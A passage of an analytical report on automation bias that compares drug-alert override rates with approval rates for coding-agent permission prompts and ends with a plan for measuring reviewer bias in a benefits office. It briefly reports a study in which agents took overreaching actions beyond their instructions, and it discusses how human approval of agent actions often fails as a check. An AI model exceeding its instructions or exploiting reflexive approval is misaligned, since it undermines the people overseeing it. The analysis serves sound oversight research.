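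## What approval and override logs show: drug alerts and coding agents

Few organisations withhold a machine's output at random, but most can count how often reviewers accept or reject it. Hospitals have published such counts for drug-safety alerts since the early 2000s. In 2026 the AI company Anthropic published similar counts for its coding agent, Claude Code.

### Overridden drug alerts

When a doctor orders a medicine that might harm the patient, prescribing software shows an alert, and the doctor can change the order or override the alert. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviews 44 studies of alerts about drugs that interact. It estimates that clinicians overrode 79.8 percent of these alerts (95 percent interval, 73.0 to 86.7).

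Many of those overrides were sensible. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies of drug alerts. In most of the studies, pharmacists, doctors or nurses judged whether overrides were appropriate. The share judged appropriate ranged from 29.4 to 100 percent. The table uses one of those studies, by Nanji and colleagues, which covered outpatients from 2009 to 2011. Its last column multiplies the override rate by the share of overrides judged inappropriate.

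| Alert | Overridden | Overrides judged appropriate | Inappropriate overrides, as a share of all alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 77.4% | 92% | 6% |
| Kidney function | 78.0% | 12% | 69% |
| Interaction between two drugs | 60.2% | 12% | 53% |
| Duplicate drug | 28.6% | 82% | 5% |

Clinicians overrode allergy and kidney alerts almost equally often, but inappropriate overrides were 11 times as common for kidney alerts, a difference that the override rate alone does not show.

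Judgements about whether an override was appropriate also need careful interpretation. In the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, the share of drug-interaction overrides judged appropriate ranged from 0 to 95 percent. Assessors within a study usually agreed closely, so much of that range probably comes from differences in the alerts, the hospitals and the criteria. The studies generally counted an override as appropriate if the doctor's stated reason met their criteria. One of the most common reasons was "will monitor", which a doctor can select without then monitoring the patient.

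An inappropriate override means rejecting a correct output, which is the opposite of automation bias. A study that examines only overrides can't find commission errors, because those come from accepting false alerts. Omission errors leave no entry in an alert log, because no alert appears. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews and found that only three even reported whether overrides were appropriate.

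### Approved agent actions

A coding agent edits files and runs commands for a developer, and it may ask permission before it acts. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97 percent of these permission prompts but rejected 39 percent of the plans the agent proposed before starting work. Anthropic takes the contrast as a sign that many people approve commands by reflex. That may be true, but the two rates would differ even if people read both with equal care, because most commands are routine and a developer can reject a plan just to ask for a different approach.

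The 97 percent figure also covers only prompts that people saw. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks, and 62 percent of users had at some time used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

Developers describe similar habits. Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), and 64 percent said they often approved at least one of seven types of agent action without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, the figure was 61 percent. A developer's careful review of the finished code is therefore poor evidence that they also check the agent's actions along the way, such as reading a password file. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve actions without close review (70 percent, against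 43 percent of those who knew of none). This gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, so it may not be only because heavy users hear of more incidents.

In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approval in about 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent among users with around 10 sessions. (A turn runs from when the agent starts working to when it stops.) Anthropic attributes both changes to experienced users watching the agent and stepping in when needed instead of approving each step.

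The rise in interruptions is weaker evidence of careful oversight than it looks. When Anthropic had its model classify 500,000 interruptions, only 32 percent supplied missing context or a correction. Another 17 percent came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7 percent because the user already had enough help to continue alone. People also have more chances to interrupt an agent that never pauses for approval. Users who reach 750 sessions liked the product enough to stay, so they may have behaved differently from other users from the start.

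### What an approval rate reveals about wrong outputs

Let $e$ be the share of outputs that are wrong, $h$ the share of right outputs that reviewers approve, and $m$ the share of wrong outputs that they approve. The overall approval rate is

$$a = (1-e)h + em, \qquad \text{so} \qquad m = \frac{a - (1-e)h}{e}$$

The log gives $a$ but not $h$. Since $h$ must lie between 0 and 1, all that follows about $m$ is

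$$\max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{1-a}{e}\right) \;\le\; m \;\le\; \min\left(1,\; \frac{a}{e}\right)$$

Suppose reviewers approved 97 percent of 1,000 commands and rejected the other 30. If 50 of the commands were bad, the reviewers must have approved at least 20 of those 50, or 40 percent. They could also have approved all 50 and rejected 30 good commands. If only 20 were bad, they could have caught anywhere from none to all of them.

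| Approval rate | Share of outputs that are wrong | Possible approval rate for wrong outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 97% | 2% | 0 to 100% |
| 97% | 5% | 40 to 100% |
| 97% | 10% | 70 to 100% |
| 20% | 50% | 0 to 40% |
| 20% | 80% | 0 to 25% |

The log is informative when reviewers reject fewer outputs than the machine gets wrong, because some errors must then have been approved. It is also informative when they approve fewer outputs than the machine gets wrong, as may happen with drug alerts. In both cases, the deployer needs another source for the machine's error rate, $e$.

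*Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* reports that prescribers at a large teaching hospital overrode 88.2 percent of 38,409 alerts about very severe interactions. Pharmacists made a recommendation in only 3.2 percent of the overrides they reviewed. If the other 96.8 percent were correct, and the same share of unreviewed overrides were too, then prescribers correctly rejected 85.4 of every 100 alerts. Even if all 11.8 accepted alerts were wrong, prescribers accepted at most $11.8/(85.4 + 11.8)$, or about 12 percent, of wrong alerts.

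In the experiment by Lyell and colleagues, students followed 64.3 percent of false alerts. The experimenters had told them that the alerts were highly accurate, whereas the hospital's prescribers apparently saw many irrelevant ones. The 12 percent is rough, because a pharmacist who makes no recommendation hasn't necessarily endorsed the override, but it suggests that the students' rate would greatly overstate commission errors in that hospital.

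Trends in the approval rate are just as ambiguous. Suppose the machine is wrong 10 percent of the time, and reviewers approve 99 percent of right outputs and 60 percent of wrong ones, or about 95 percent overall. If the machine improves and is wrong only 5 percent of the time, approval rises to about 97 percent with no change in how people review. Approval also rises to about 97 percent if the machine stays the same and reviewers start approving 80 percent of wrong outputs.

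This ambiguity affects *Habituation at the Gate* (2026), a study of people reviewing code written by AI agents. Approval rose over time while reviewers wrote 28 percent fewer comments, and the reviewers whose approval rose most tended to cut their comments most. *Habituation at the Gate* favours habituation as the explanation, meaning that people inspect less after repeated good experiences, but better code would also get more approvals and fewer comments. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025 while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, so some of the fall was probably justified.

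### Known error rates without a baseline

Experiments can measure $m$ directly. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not for what. They rejected the command 13.6 percent of the time, so $m$ was 86.4 percent. An automated check that Anthropic was about to make the default blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

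The testers worked in an environment built for the study, with none of their own files at risk, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic was also using the result to justify replacing manual approval. Still, 86 percent is high enough that the problem would be serious even if both factors inflated the figure considerably.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports lower rates from a simulation in which people supervised an agent that sometimes exceeded its instructions. Participants who had to review every action allowed 96 of the 238 overreaching actions they saw, or 40 percent. Participants who wrote their own rules for when the agent should ask permission allowed 133 of the 199 they saw, or 67 percent. However, the two groups did not judge the same mix of actions, because the second group saw only those that required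 permission under their rules.

Neither experiment measured what people would have done without the agent, so none of these figures is a measure of automation bias. Few developers would type a clearly dangerous command themselves, so the bias in Anthropic's study could be close to the full 86 points. The baseline for overreach is harder to guess, because a person doing the same work might also take a shortcut or open a file they did not need.

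The experiment by Lyell and colleagues shows that $m$ can be misleading on its own. In that study, $m$ was higher for missing alerts than for false alarms, but the bias was only about half as large because, even without the aid, students missed many dangerous medicines and rarely dropped safe ones.

### Review time

Many logs also record how long each decision took. If a reviewer decides faster than anyone could read the necessary material, the reviewer can't have checked the case fully. ProPublica reported that doctors at Cigna, an American health insurer, denied over 300,000 payment requests in two months using a system that let them do so without opening the patient's file. They spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Since times can't be negative, that average means at most 2 percent of the cases took a minute or more.

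Even without timings, the number of decisions can put an upper limit on the average review time. One Cigna doctor denied roughly 60,000 claims in a month. Someone who did nothing else for 160 working hours could have spent an average of about 9.6 seconds on each claim.

These speeds do not show that the denials were wrong, or that the doctors would have decided differently without the software. According to The Hospitalist, Cigna says it uses the technology to verify the coding on standard, low-cost procedures. If that was the whole task, a doctor may not have needed the patient's file. Whether the doctors reviewed the claims too quickly depends on what a proper check includes.

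The text on the screen can be a poor guide to how long a proper review takes. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that approval prompts show commands rather than their effects. A developer can read a request to run a short setup script in a second, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains. A deployer could set a minimum plausible time by timing experienced reviewers as they check some cases properly but as fast as they can. It should exclude cases the reviewer had already seen, because a developer watching the agent may have checked a command before the prompt appeared.

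A slow decision doesn't prove that the reviewer was careful, because the recorded time may include time in a queue, a meeting or a lunch break. *Habituation at the Gate* reports that the time to a decision rose, but attributes this to longer queues and concludes that active review became shorter. People can also follow wrong advice after consulting all the information they need, as some participants did in experiments cited by Lyell and colleagues.

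### Sound uses of logs

Sudden changes are easy to see in logs. If reviewers make 1,000 decisions a week and reject 3 percent, chance alone would usually keep weekly rejections between about 20 and 40, so a week with only 10 is worth investigating. The cause could be a software update, a new type of case or a tired team, so the deployer also needs a record of what changed and when. Claude Code's switch to automated checks for many new sessions in August 2026, for example, changed which actions reached a person, so approval rates from before and after the switch are not comparable.

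For slower changes, Ray and colleagues propose tracking appropriate responses and treating a sustained fall below an established baseline as a sign of alert fatigue, after allowing for other causes. The raw approval rate can rise because the machine has improved or because reviewers have become less careful, and this measure would help tell the two apart. Nobody has validated it yet, and it requires someone to judge which responses were appropriate.

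Logs can also reveal faults in the alerts themselves. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes a hospital alert that was meant for staff admitting patients but also fired when an outpatient clinician opened a record. In the teaching hospital's data, 49.8 percent of the very severe alerts were about one pair of blood thinners, so improving a single rule could spare prescribers a large share of the interruptions.

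Logs are also useful for choosing where to test. Sensible places to start include decisions made in less than the minimum plausible time, alert types that almost everyone overrides, and reviewers who never reject anything. If a queue assigns cases at random, a large gap between two reviewers' approval rates shows that they judge differently, but not which is right. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends combining approval times, edits and rejections with a sample of re-reviewed decisions and planted errors that the system blocks before they take effect. Many developers would first have to start looking at their logs, since only 20 percent of those Wu and colleagues surveyed said they logged or audited agents' actions.

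The approval rate would stop being a useful warning sign if it became a target, because reviewers told to reject 10 percent of outputs can comply by rejecting good ones. Approvals can also mislead software that learns permissions from them. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), who interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*, warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference. The software could then grant standing permission for actions that a developer approved only because they were tired.

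## Why the size of the effect changes between settings

Published figures for automation bias differ partly because researchers have measured different quantities, and partly because people respond differently to wrong outputs in different settings. A deployer who wants to use a published figure has to separate these two causes. The table lists one main result from each of the eight cases.

| Case | Reviewers | How often the machine was wrong | Baseline | Knew of the test? | Evidence they could consult | Result |
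|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain scans with false AI marks | 9 radiologists | 10 of 20 scans | Same scans without AI | Knew of a study, not its design | The full scan | "Certainly no aneurysm" ratings fell by 40, 13 and 0 points, from least to most experienced |
| Mammograms in clinic and laboratory | 14 radiologists, 6 of them in both settings | Not measured | None for the software | Only in the laboratory | The mammogram | Missed 30% of cancers in the clinic, 12% in the laboratory |
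| Aircraft identification | 236 cadets, 702 members of the public | Half of the advice | Own first answer | Knew of a study | A picture, for a few seconds | Followed wrong advice 8% (cadets) and 18% (public) of the time |
| Fake cheating alerts | Exam proctors | All planted alerts; the live model flags about 1% of honest test takers | Earlier review without an alert | No | Recording of the exam | Accepted 50% of fake alerts, then 29% under new guidelines |
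| Planted weapon images | 728 airport screeners | No detector in use | All work was unaided | Knew of planted images, not which bags | X-ray image | Missed roughly one weapon in ten |
| Faulty risk scores | Child welfare hotline workers | 78% of scores, mostly by a few points | Similar families without the wrong label | No test; unaware of the fault | County records | A wrong label raised investigations by about 13 points |
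| Withheld bail printouts | Mainly one court commissioner | Unknown | Cases with the printout hidden at random | Yes | The hearing and the lawyers' arguments | Agreement rose by 5.6 points |
| Approval and override logs | Doctors; software developers | Usually unknown | None | No test | Patient's file; text of the command | Doctors overrode 80% of drug-interaction alerts; developers approved 97% of prompts |

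### Comparable figures

Only the results for brain scans and fake cheating alerts fit the definition of automation bias. Even for the cheating alerts, the unaided rate of nearly zero is an assumption.

The bail figure combines the influence of right and wrong recommendations. The hotline figure compares families with and without a wrong label, but the tool was in use for both. In the aircraft experiment, nobody judged the pictures a second time without advice, so some people might have switched to the wrong answer anyway. The mammogram, airport and log figures do not compare decisions made with a wrong output to decisions made without one.

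Several other experiments described earlier do fit the definition. For false alarms, the results range from an 18-point improvement among the Nottingham mammography readers to 57 points of extra error among medical students who saw false drug alerts. For missing flags, they range from at most 14 points among airport screeners looking for bombs in trays to 38 points in the flight simulator.

The exam queue is the only live setting among these, and its effects of 50 and 29 points are towards the high end for false alarms. One company's queue isn't enough to establish a general pattern, but it gives deployers no reason to assume the bias shrinks when people are doing their real jobs.

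Even these figures count different things: a loss of certainty in the aneurysm study, but a wrong decision in the exam queue.

### Causes with some evidence behind them

Reviewers seem less prone to automation bias when the case itself contains clear evidence. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues studied radiologists who had flagged mammograms without AI and then read them again with AI, and counted how often they dropped the flag. When the radiologists had noted only one sign of cancer, they dropped about a quarter of their flags. When they had noted three or more, the first reader dropped 6 percent and the second reader 2 percent. Most of the 168 dropped flags were false alarms, but 57 were on women who had cancer.

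Several of the other cases also suggest that people catch more errors when they can see evidence of them. Hotline workers could look up the correct records behind a faulty score, and crowd workers caught most errors that looked like typing mistakes. But access to evidence is not enough if the evidence is ambiguous, such as a glance away from the screen in an exam recording.

The size of the bias also depends on how far the machine's threshold is from the reviewers'. In the Swedish experiment, half of the women had cancer, and individual readers flagged 59 percent of the mammograms without AI. The AI, which its operators had tuned for ordinary screening, flagged 36 percent. With its help, the readers flagged 46 percent, changing 168 readings from suspicious to normal but only six from normal to suspicious.

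In the original screening, radiologists had flagged 34 percent of the same mammograms, almost the same share as the AI, so the AI would probably have changed their decisions much less. A test set full of cancers can therefore exaggerate omission errors, because it can make readers more suspicious than they are at work. An AI that flags fewer cases than they do can then reduce the share they flag by more.

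Reliance can also change over time. In *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?*, by Zhang, Tong and colleagues, 47 people read 50 short biographies and chose each person's occupation from five options, with an AI's prediction shown. Each block of five biographies included one wrong prediction. In the group that did all 50 in one sitting, the fitted share who agreed with the wrong prediction rose from about 47 percent in the first block to 60 percent in the tenth.

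Zhang and colleagues suspected that long, tiring sessions caused the rise, so they had other participants do the blocks one at a time, at least an hour apart. This made no clear difference, but it was a poor test of fatigue because the participants found the many short sessions annoying. The comparison also had no group working without AI. People may instead come to trust a system as they use it, in which case a short experiment would understate the bias in a queue where people work with the same machine for years.

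Long exposure to AI may also change the baseline, which is how well people perform without it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland, who look for precancerous growths in the bowel. In procedures without AI, they found at least one growth in 28.4 percent of patients before their centres introduced an AI detector and in 22.4 percent afterwards. The study compared two three-month periods without random assignment, so a change in the mix of patients could explain the fall.

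If using the AI eroded reviewers' skill, measuring automation bias could give a falsely reassuring result. Suppose reviewers miss 20 percent of problems unaided and 50 percent when the AI fails to flag them, a bias of 30 percentage points. If their unaided miss rate rises to 26 percent and their miss rate with the AI stays at 50 percent, the bias falls to 24 points, even though they are no better at catching the AI's errors.

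### Causes that are still conjecture

Machine errors are usually much rarer in live work than in experiments, and people may check less carefully when a machine is nearly always right, which would make the bias larger in live work. In a classic human-factors experiment using a flight simulator, an aid that handled 88 of 100 events correctly still caused a large bias, but the experiment did not test a less reliable aid for comparison.

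An experiment with airport screeners comes closer to testing the effect of rarity. Halving the number of misleading marks on knife images did not improve the screeners' overall detection. Each mark may therefore have impaired detection more when marks were rarer, unless the marks changed how screeners searched every image. Because of the prevalence effect, rarity could also raise errors equally with and without the machine, leaving the bias unchanged.

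High stakes could reduce the bias if people must answer for the accuracy of a decision, which gives them a reason to check it, or increase the bias if they must explain every disagreement with a machine, which gives them a reason to agree. One radiologist told Kim and colleagues that referring doctors become uneasy when they hear of an AI finding, so radiologists have to justify dismissing it. Many of the radiologists also worried little about aneurysms the AI might miss, because they assumed its makers had tuned it to catch nearly everything. In a clinic like theirs, accountability might increase commission errors without reducing omission errors.

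A heavy workload should increase reliance on automation, since checking takes time, but none of the eight cases tested this by varying the workload at random. Faster work alone is weak evidence of bias. The very experienced radiologists in the aneurysm study read scans 23 percent faster with AI, yet where it had raised a false alarm, they gave just as many "certainly no aneurysm" ratings as they did without it. AI can also add to the workload. AuntMinnie reports that the Nottingham readers took a median of 34 seconds on mammograms with four or more AI marks and 25 seconds on those with none.

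Feedback should reduce the bias if it lets reviewers learn where the machine fails. Airport screeners learn at once whether they caught a planted weapon, but reviewers in many queues never find out whether they were right. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a model that hundreds of American hospitals were already using to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, when outside researchers checked it on 38,455 hospital stays. The model had missed two thirds of the sepsis cases, and about 88 percent of its alerts were false. A clinician who sees one alert at a time has little chance of noticing such a pattern.

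People who know that researchers are watching may take more care, which would make the bias look smaller in an experiment than at work. This could explain why the forensic analysts made more errors on disguised samples than on announced ones. But extra care could also reduce errors by the same amount with and without the machine, which would leave the bias unchanged. To find out, a deployer could give two groups of reviewers the same planted wrong outputs, along with some unaided cases, and tell only one group about the test.

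### Published effects and effects in the field

Small experiments and selective publication can inflate published estimates of an effect even if everyone reports their own data honestly. Suppose a wrong output from the machine raises the error rate by 10 percentage points, and many teams measure this by comparing 30 readings with the machine and 30 without it. Chance would typically move each team's result by about 13 points, so only results of about 25 points or more would be statistically significant. If journals accepted only significant increases in error, every published estimate would be at least about two and a half times the true effect.

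The best measurement of this problem comes from research on nudges, which are small changes in how organisations present choices. In *RCTs to Scale*, DellaVigna and Linos (2022) compared nudge experiments published in academic journals with all the trials run by two large American nudge units, which test such changes for government agencies. The average nudge raised take-up by 8.7 percentage points in the journal experiments and by 1.4 points in the units' trials. They estimate that selective publication, made worse by small samples, explains about 70 percent of the gap. Differences between the nudges explain most of the rest.

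Automation bias is a different subject from nudging, so a deployer should not divide every published figure on it by six. Researchers also sometimes publish null results alongside striking ones, as Kim and colleagues did for the very experienced radiologists in their study. But the nudge trials are a good reason to give more weight to large experiments and to organisations that report every test they run.

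In a broader comparison across psychology, laboratory and field results appear to agree more closely. *Revisiting Truth or Triviality* (Mitchell, 2012) collected 217 pairs of laboratory and field results from 82 meta-analyses. After one outlier was excluded, the correlation between effects in the two settings was 0.71. The average effect was 0.17 in both settings, and the mean difference between them was 0.01.

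The differences varied widely from topic to topic, with a standard deviation of 0.18, so the gap between laboratory and field was often as large as the average effect itself. Mitchell also found that 22.7 percent of small laboratory effects changed direction in the field, compared with 2.6 percent of large ones. By that standard, the 40-point fall among inexperienced radiologists is more likely to reappear in a hospital than the 13-point fall among their moderately experienced colleagues.

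The nudge and psychology results are compatible. Mitchell's laboratory and field figures both came from meta-analyses, which rely heavily on published studies, so selective publication could have inflated both. DellaVigna and Linos, by contrast, compared published experiments with a complete record of trials. A laboratory result can therefore agree with published field results and still be too large.

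Mitchell's results also varied by branch of psychology. The correlation between laboratory and field effects was 0.89 in industrial and organisational psychology, which studies people at work, and 0.53 in social psychology. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Great Results in the Psych Lab*, Mitchell suggests that workplace researchers' laboratory results match field results more closely because they try to recreate the real task in the laboratory. If so, studies of radiologists reading real scans are a better guide to automation bias in a hospital than studies of crowd workers predicting reoffending. Mitchell advises judging each result "finding by finding, setting by setting".

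### Transport to one queue

When an experiment reports results for separate groups, or strata, a deployer can reweight them to match its own queue:

$$B_{\text{queue}} = \sum_k w_k B_k$$

Here $B_k$ is the bias that the experiment found in stratum $k$, and $w_k$ is the share of the queue's wrong outputs that people in that stratum review. The shares add up to 1.

In the aneurysm study, the three experience groups were the same size, so the falls of 40.0, 13.3 and 0 points average 17.8. Now take a department where inexperienced, moderately experienced and very experienced radiologists review 10, 30 and 60 percent of the scans with false marks:

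$$0.10 \times 40.0 + 0.30 \times 13.3 + 0.60 \times 0 = 8.0$$

The estimate for this department is less than half of the study's average, only because its staff are more experienced.

Each group's weight must be its share of the wrong outputs reviewed, which can differ from its share of the department's staff. If inexperienced radiologists cover the night shift and the AI makes more false marks on scans from emergency patients, those radiologists might review 30 percent of the false marks. If the other two groups review 30 and 40 percent, the estimate doubles to 16.0 points.

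The choice of outcome matters even more. The table applies the same weights to two other outcomes from the study. Specificity here is the share of patients without an aneurysm in whom the radiologist reported none. A rating of "likely" or "certainly" present counts as reporting one. Positive numbers mean that radiologists did worse with AI.

| Outcome, in points | Inexperienced | Moderately experienced | Very experienced | Equal groups | Department of 10, 30 and 60% |
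|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer "certainly no aneurysm" ratings | 40.0 | 13.3 | 0 | 17.8 | 8.0 |
| More follow-up recommendations | 40.0 | 3.3 | −6.7 | 12.2 | 1.0 |
| Lower specificity | 15 | −9 | −6 | 0 | −4.8 |

The same experiment implies a loss of 8 points, a loss of 1 point or a gain of nearly 5, depending on what the department counts. A department worried about unnecessary scans should use the follow-up figures.

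### Limits of the calculation

Each group's result comes from only 30 readings with AI and 30 without. If the readings were independent, the 95 percent interval around the department's 8.0 points would run from about −9 to 25. The interval around the equal-groups average would be narrower, about 4 to 32, because the department's estimate depends mostly on one group. The real uncertainty is larger because each group has only three radiologists.

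A queue may also include people whom the experiment did not test. Suppose general practitioners review a fifth of the department's false marks and the three tested groups share the rest in the same proportions as before. The tested groups contribute $0.8 \times 8.0$, or 6.4 points. If the bias among general practitioners could be anything from 0 to 40 points, the department's total lies between 6.4 and 14.4. Reporting that range is better than leaving the general practitioners out, which would assume that their bias equals the average across the tested groups.

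An effect may not transport between settings because the people differ, but Egami and Hartman's causal inference framework also covers differences in treatments, outcomes and contexts. In the aneurysm study, the treatment included an instruction to look at the AI's marks before the original scan. A department whose radiologists look at the scan first is using a different treatment. Its context may also differ, for example in workload or in how often the AI is wrong, and reweighting by experience doesn't correct for differences in treatment or context.

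More data from the same experiment can't show how the effect changes with context, because everyone in it worked under the same conditions. Boyarsky, Egami and Namkoong (2026), in *A Sensitivity Framework for Assessing External Validity*, show that even results from several settings often leave the effect in a new one undetermined. Their small two-setting example is easy to adapt to a review queue.

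Suppose automation bias is 10 points where machine errors are common and stakes are low, and 22 points where errors are rare and stakes are high. A deployer's queue has rare errors and low stakes. If the two influences simply add up, then

$$\theta_{\text{rare}} + \theta_{\text{stakes}} = 12, \qquad B_{\text{queue}} = 10 + \theta_{\text{rare}}$$

where each $\theta$ is the number of points that one change adds to the bias. Rarity might add all 12 points, or it might add 20 while high stakes remove 8. The bias in the queue would be 22 points in one case and 30 in the other, and both fit the data perfectly.

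To estimate the bias in the queue, the deployer has to assume something about the size of each influence. If neither can change the bias by more than 10 points, rarity must add between 2 and 10, so the bias in the queue is between 12 and 20 points. If the limit is 15 points, the range widens to between 7 and 25. Boyarsky and colleagues recommend adding such assumptions one at a time and reporting how each changes the range, so that readers can see how much of the conclusion comes from the data.

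Their main application uses trials of small loans in six countries to predict the effect in a seventh. Six countries allow only five independent comparisons, but the model has nine terms for differences in lending conditions. Research on automation bias has a similar problem. The eight cases would allow only seven independent comparisons even if they had all measured the same quantity, and they differ in at least eight ways, including the rarity of errors, stakes, accountability, workload, evidence, feedback, exposure and awareness of the test. No statistical adjustment can separate the effects of all these differences without further assumptions.

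### Harm per thousand cases

The harm to the people whose cases pass through a queue depends on how often the machine is wrong as well as on the size of the bias. If $e$ is the share of cases with a wrong output and $B$ is the bias as a proportion, then

$$\text{extra errors per 1,000 cases} = 1{,}000 \times e \times B$$

The exam rows in the table use the false alarm rate that Belzak and colleagues reported, and they assume that proctors treat real false alarms like planted ones. The false mark rates in the aneurysm rows are invented.

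| Queue | Cases with a false alarm | Bias, in points | Extra errors per 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest exam takers, original guidelines | 1% | 50 | 5.0 |
| Honest exam takers, revised guidelines | 1% | 29 | 2.9 |
| Aneurysm department, fewer false marks | 5% | 8 | 4.0 |
| Aneurysm department, more false marks | 20% | 8 | 16.0 |

If a fifth of its scans had false marks, the department would have over three times as many extra errors as the exam queue under its original guidelines, even though the department's bias is less than a sixth as large. The errors counted here are scans that lose a "certainly no aneurysm" rating. If the department counted unnecessary follow-up recommendations instead, it would have 2 extra errors per 1,000 rather than 16.

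The formula can also be used to check whether a more reliable machine could do more harm by making people complacent. Suppose a machine is wrong on 10 percent of cases and the bias is 20 points, which gives 20 extra errors per 1,000 cases. If an upgrade cuts the machine's error rate to 1 percent, it produces only 10 wrong outputs per 1,000 cases, so there could be at most 10 extra errors even if reviewers accepted them all. After a smaller improvement, extra errors could still rise. If the error rate fell only to 8 percent and the bias rose to 30 points, they would increase from 20 to 24 per 1,000.

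False alarms and missed problems need separate calculations because their effects can have opposite signs. Among the Nottingham readers, the AI increased errors by 32 percentage points on cancers it missed and reduced them by 18 points on healthy cases it wrongly flagged. Suppose 6 in every 1,000 women have cancer, and the AI misses a fifth of those cancers and wrongly flags 5 percent of healthy women. If the Nottingham effects held, for every 1,000 women radiologists would miss about 0.4 more cancers among those the AI missed and recall about 9 fewer healthy women among those it wrongly flagged.

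Whether the AI's mistakes do more harm than good depends on how much worse a missed cancer is than an unnecessary recall. In this example, they do more harm if a missed cancer is more than about 23 times as bad. Simply adding these numbers together would suggest that the mistakes do more good than harm, because it counts both errors as equally bad.

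## A measurement plan for one review queue

Published results leave a wide range of possible sizes for automation bias in any one queue, so a deployer that needs a reliable figure has to measure its own. The most direct method is to add cases the machine actually got wrong to the queue, show reviewers the wrong output on some and no output on the others, and compare how often they decide wrongly in each group.

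A hypothetical housing benefit office has 20 reviewers, who each decide 50 claims a day. Software checks every claim and flags 10 percent as probably ineligible. One flag in five is false, so 2 percent of all claims carry a false flag. A reviewer looks at the flag and the application, then pays or refuses the claim.

The office first has to choose which error to measure. Here it is a commission error: refusing an eligible household after a false flag. The office also has to decide how to count other responses before it sees the results, so that it can't pick whichever definition makes them look better. For example, a reviewer who asks for another payslip hasn't refused the claim, but the delay could leave a family short of rent. The office could count only refusals as errors and report requests for documents separately.

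### Finding real machine errors

The office needs about 100 false flags that its own software produced, and it should look for them in a random sample of past flags. Successful appeals are easy to collect, but they leave out families who never appealed. Flags that reviewers rejected leave out the errors that reviewers missed.

Experienced staff then have to identify the false flags by re-reviewing the claims without seeing the flag or the original decision. One re-reviewer isn't enough, because most flags are correct, and even a low error rate on those would make many of them look false. The table shows the expected numbers for 600 past flags if each re-reviewer is wrong on 10 percent of claims, independently of the other.

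| | Ineligible households (flag correct) | Eligible households (flag false) | Share of apparent false flags that are really correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags in the sample | 480 | 120 | |
| One re-reviewer finds the household eligible | 48 | 108 | 31% |
| Both find the household eligible | 5 | 97 | 5% |

In practice, a misleading claim may fool both people, so the last figure will probably be higher than 5 percent. Requiring agreement also removes some of the hardest claims, which could make the planted errors easier to catch than typical ones. Extra evidence, such as a call to the employer, can settle some disagreements and keep those claims in the sample.

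The second re-reviewer only needs to judge the 156 claims that the first found eligible, mixed with about 100 others so that the second can't infer the first's verdict from the selection. The two re-reviewers make roughly 850 judgements in total, which would take one person 17 days at the queue's usual pace. If the software has changed since it produced the flags, the office should run the current version on the claims and keep only those it still flags.

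### Two versions of each claim

The office makes two copies of each of 100 claims, one with the false flag and one with the label "not checked automatically". It sends them to two different reviewers, neither of whom decided the original, and chooses at random who gets which copy. Over eight weeks, each reviewer receives 10 planted claims, five of each version, so both arms of the test contain the same claims and the same reviewers.

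Without the label, reviewers could take the missing flag as a sign that a claim is sound, and the office would lose its unaided baseline. But the label would reveal the test if it appeared only on planted claims. The office therefore also hides the software's output on a random 5 percent of ordinary claims and labels them, about 2,000 in eight weeks.

The copies need new names and reference numbers but must keep any details that affect the decision. Evans and colleagues, for example, kept each woman's true year of birth on the mammograms they planted.

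The office decides 40,000 claims in eight weeks, and the planted claims add only 200. False flags stay nearly as rare as usual, rising from 2.0 to 2.2 percent of claims.

### How many cases the test needs

Let $p_0$ be the error rate without output and $p_1$ the error rate with the wrong output. The number of cases needed in each arm is approximately

$$n = \frac{(z_{\text{significance}} + z_{\text{power}})^2\,[\,p_0(1-p_0) + p_1(1-p_1)\,]}{(p_1 - p_0)^2}$$

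Power is the chance that the test will find a statistically significant difference if the difference is as large as assumed. For a two-sided test at 5 percent significance and 80 percent power, the two $z$ values are 1.96 and 0.84. Suppose the office expects reviewers to refuse 10 percent of these households without a flag and 25 percent with a false one. Then

$$n = \frac{7.85 \times (0.0900 + 0.1875)}{0.15^2} \approx 97$$

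Rounding up to 100 leaves room for a few unusable cases. Smaller effects require many more.

| Error without output | Error with wrong output | Bias | Cases per arm, approximately |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40% | 30 points | 30 |
| 10% | 25% | 15 points | 100 |
| 10% | 20% | 10 points | 200 |
| 10% | 15% | 5 points | 680 |

The office should test enough cases to detect the smallest bias that would change its practice. If a bias of 10 points would lead it to rewrite its guidelines, 100 cases per arm are too few.

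The formula assumes that decisions are independent, although a strict reviewer will refuse more claims than a lenient one. When everyone judges both versions, strictness affects both arms and mostly cancels out. It doesn't cancel if some reviewers see only flagged copies and others see only unflagged ones. An office might have to assign whole reviewers in this way if its software can't hide the output for one claim at a time. The number of cases per arm then rises to

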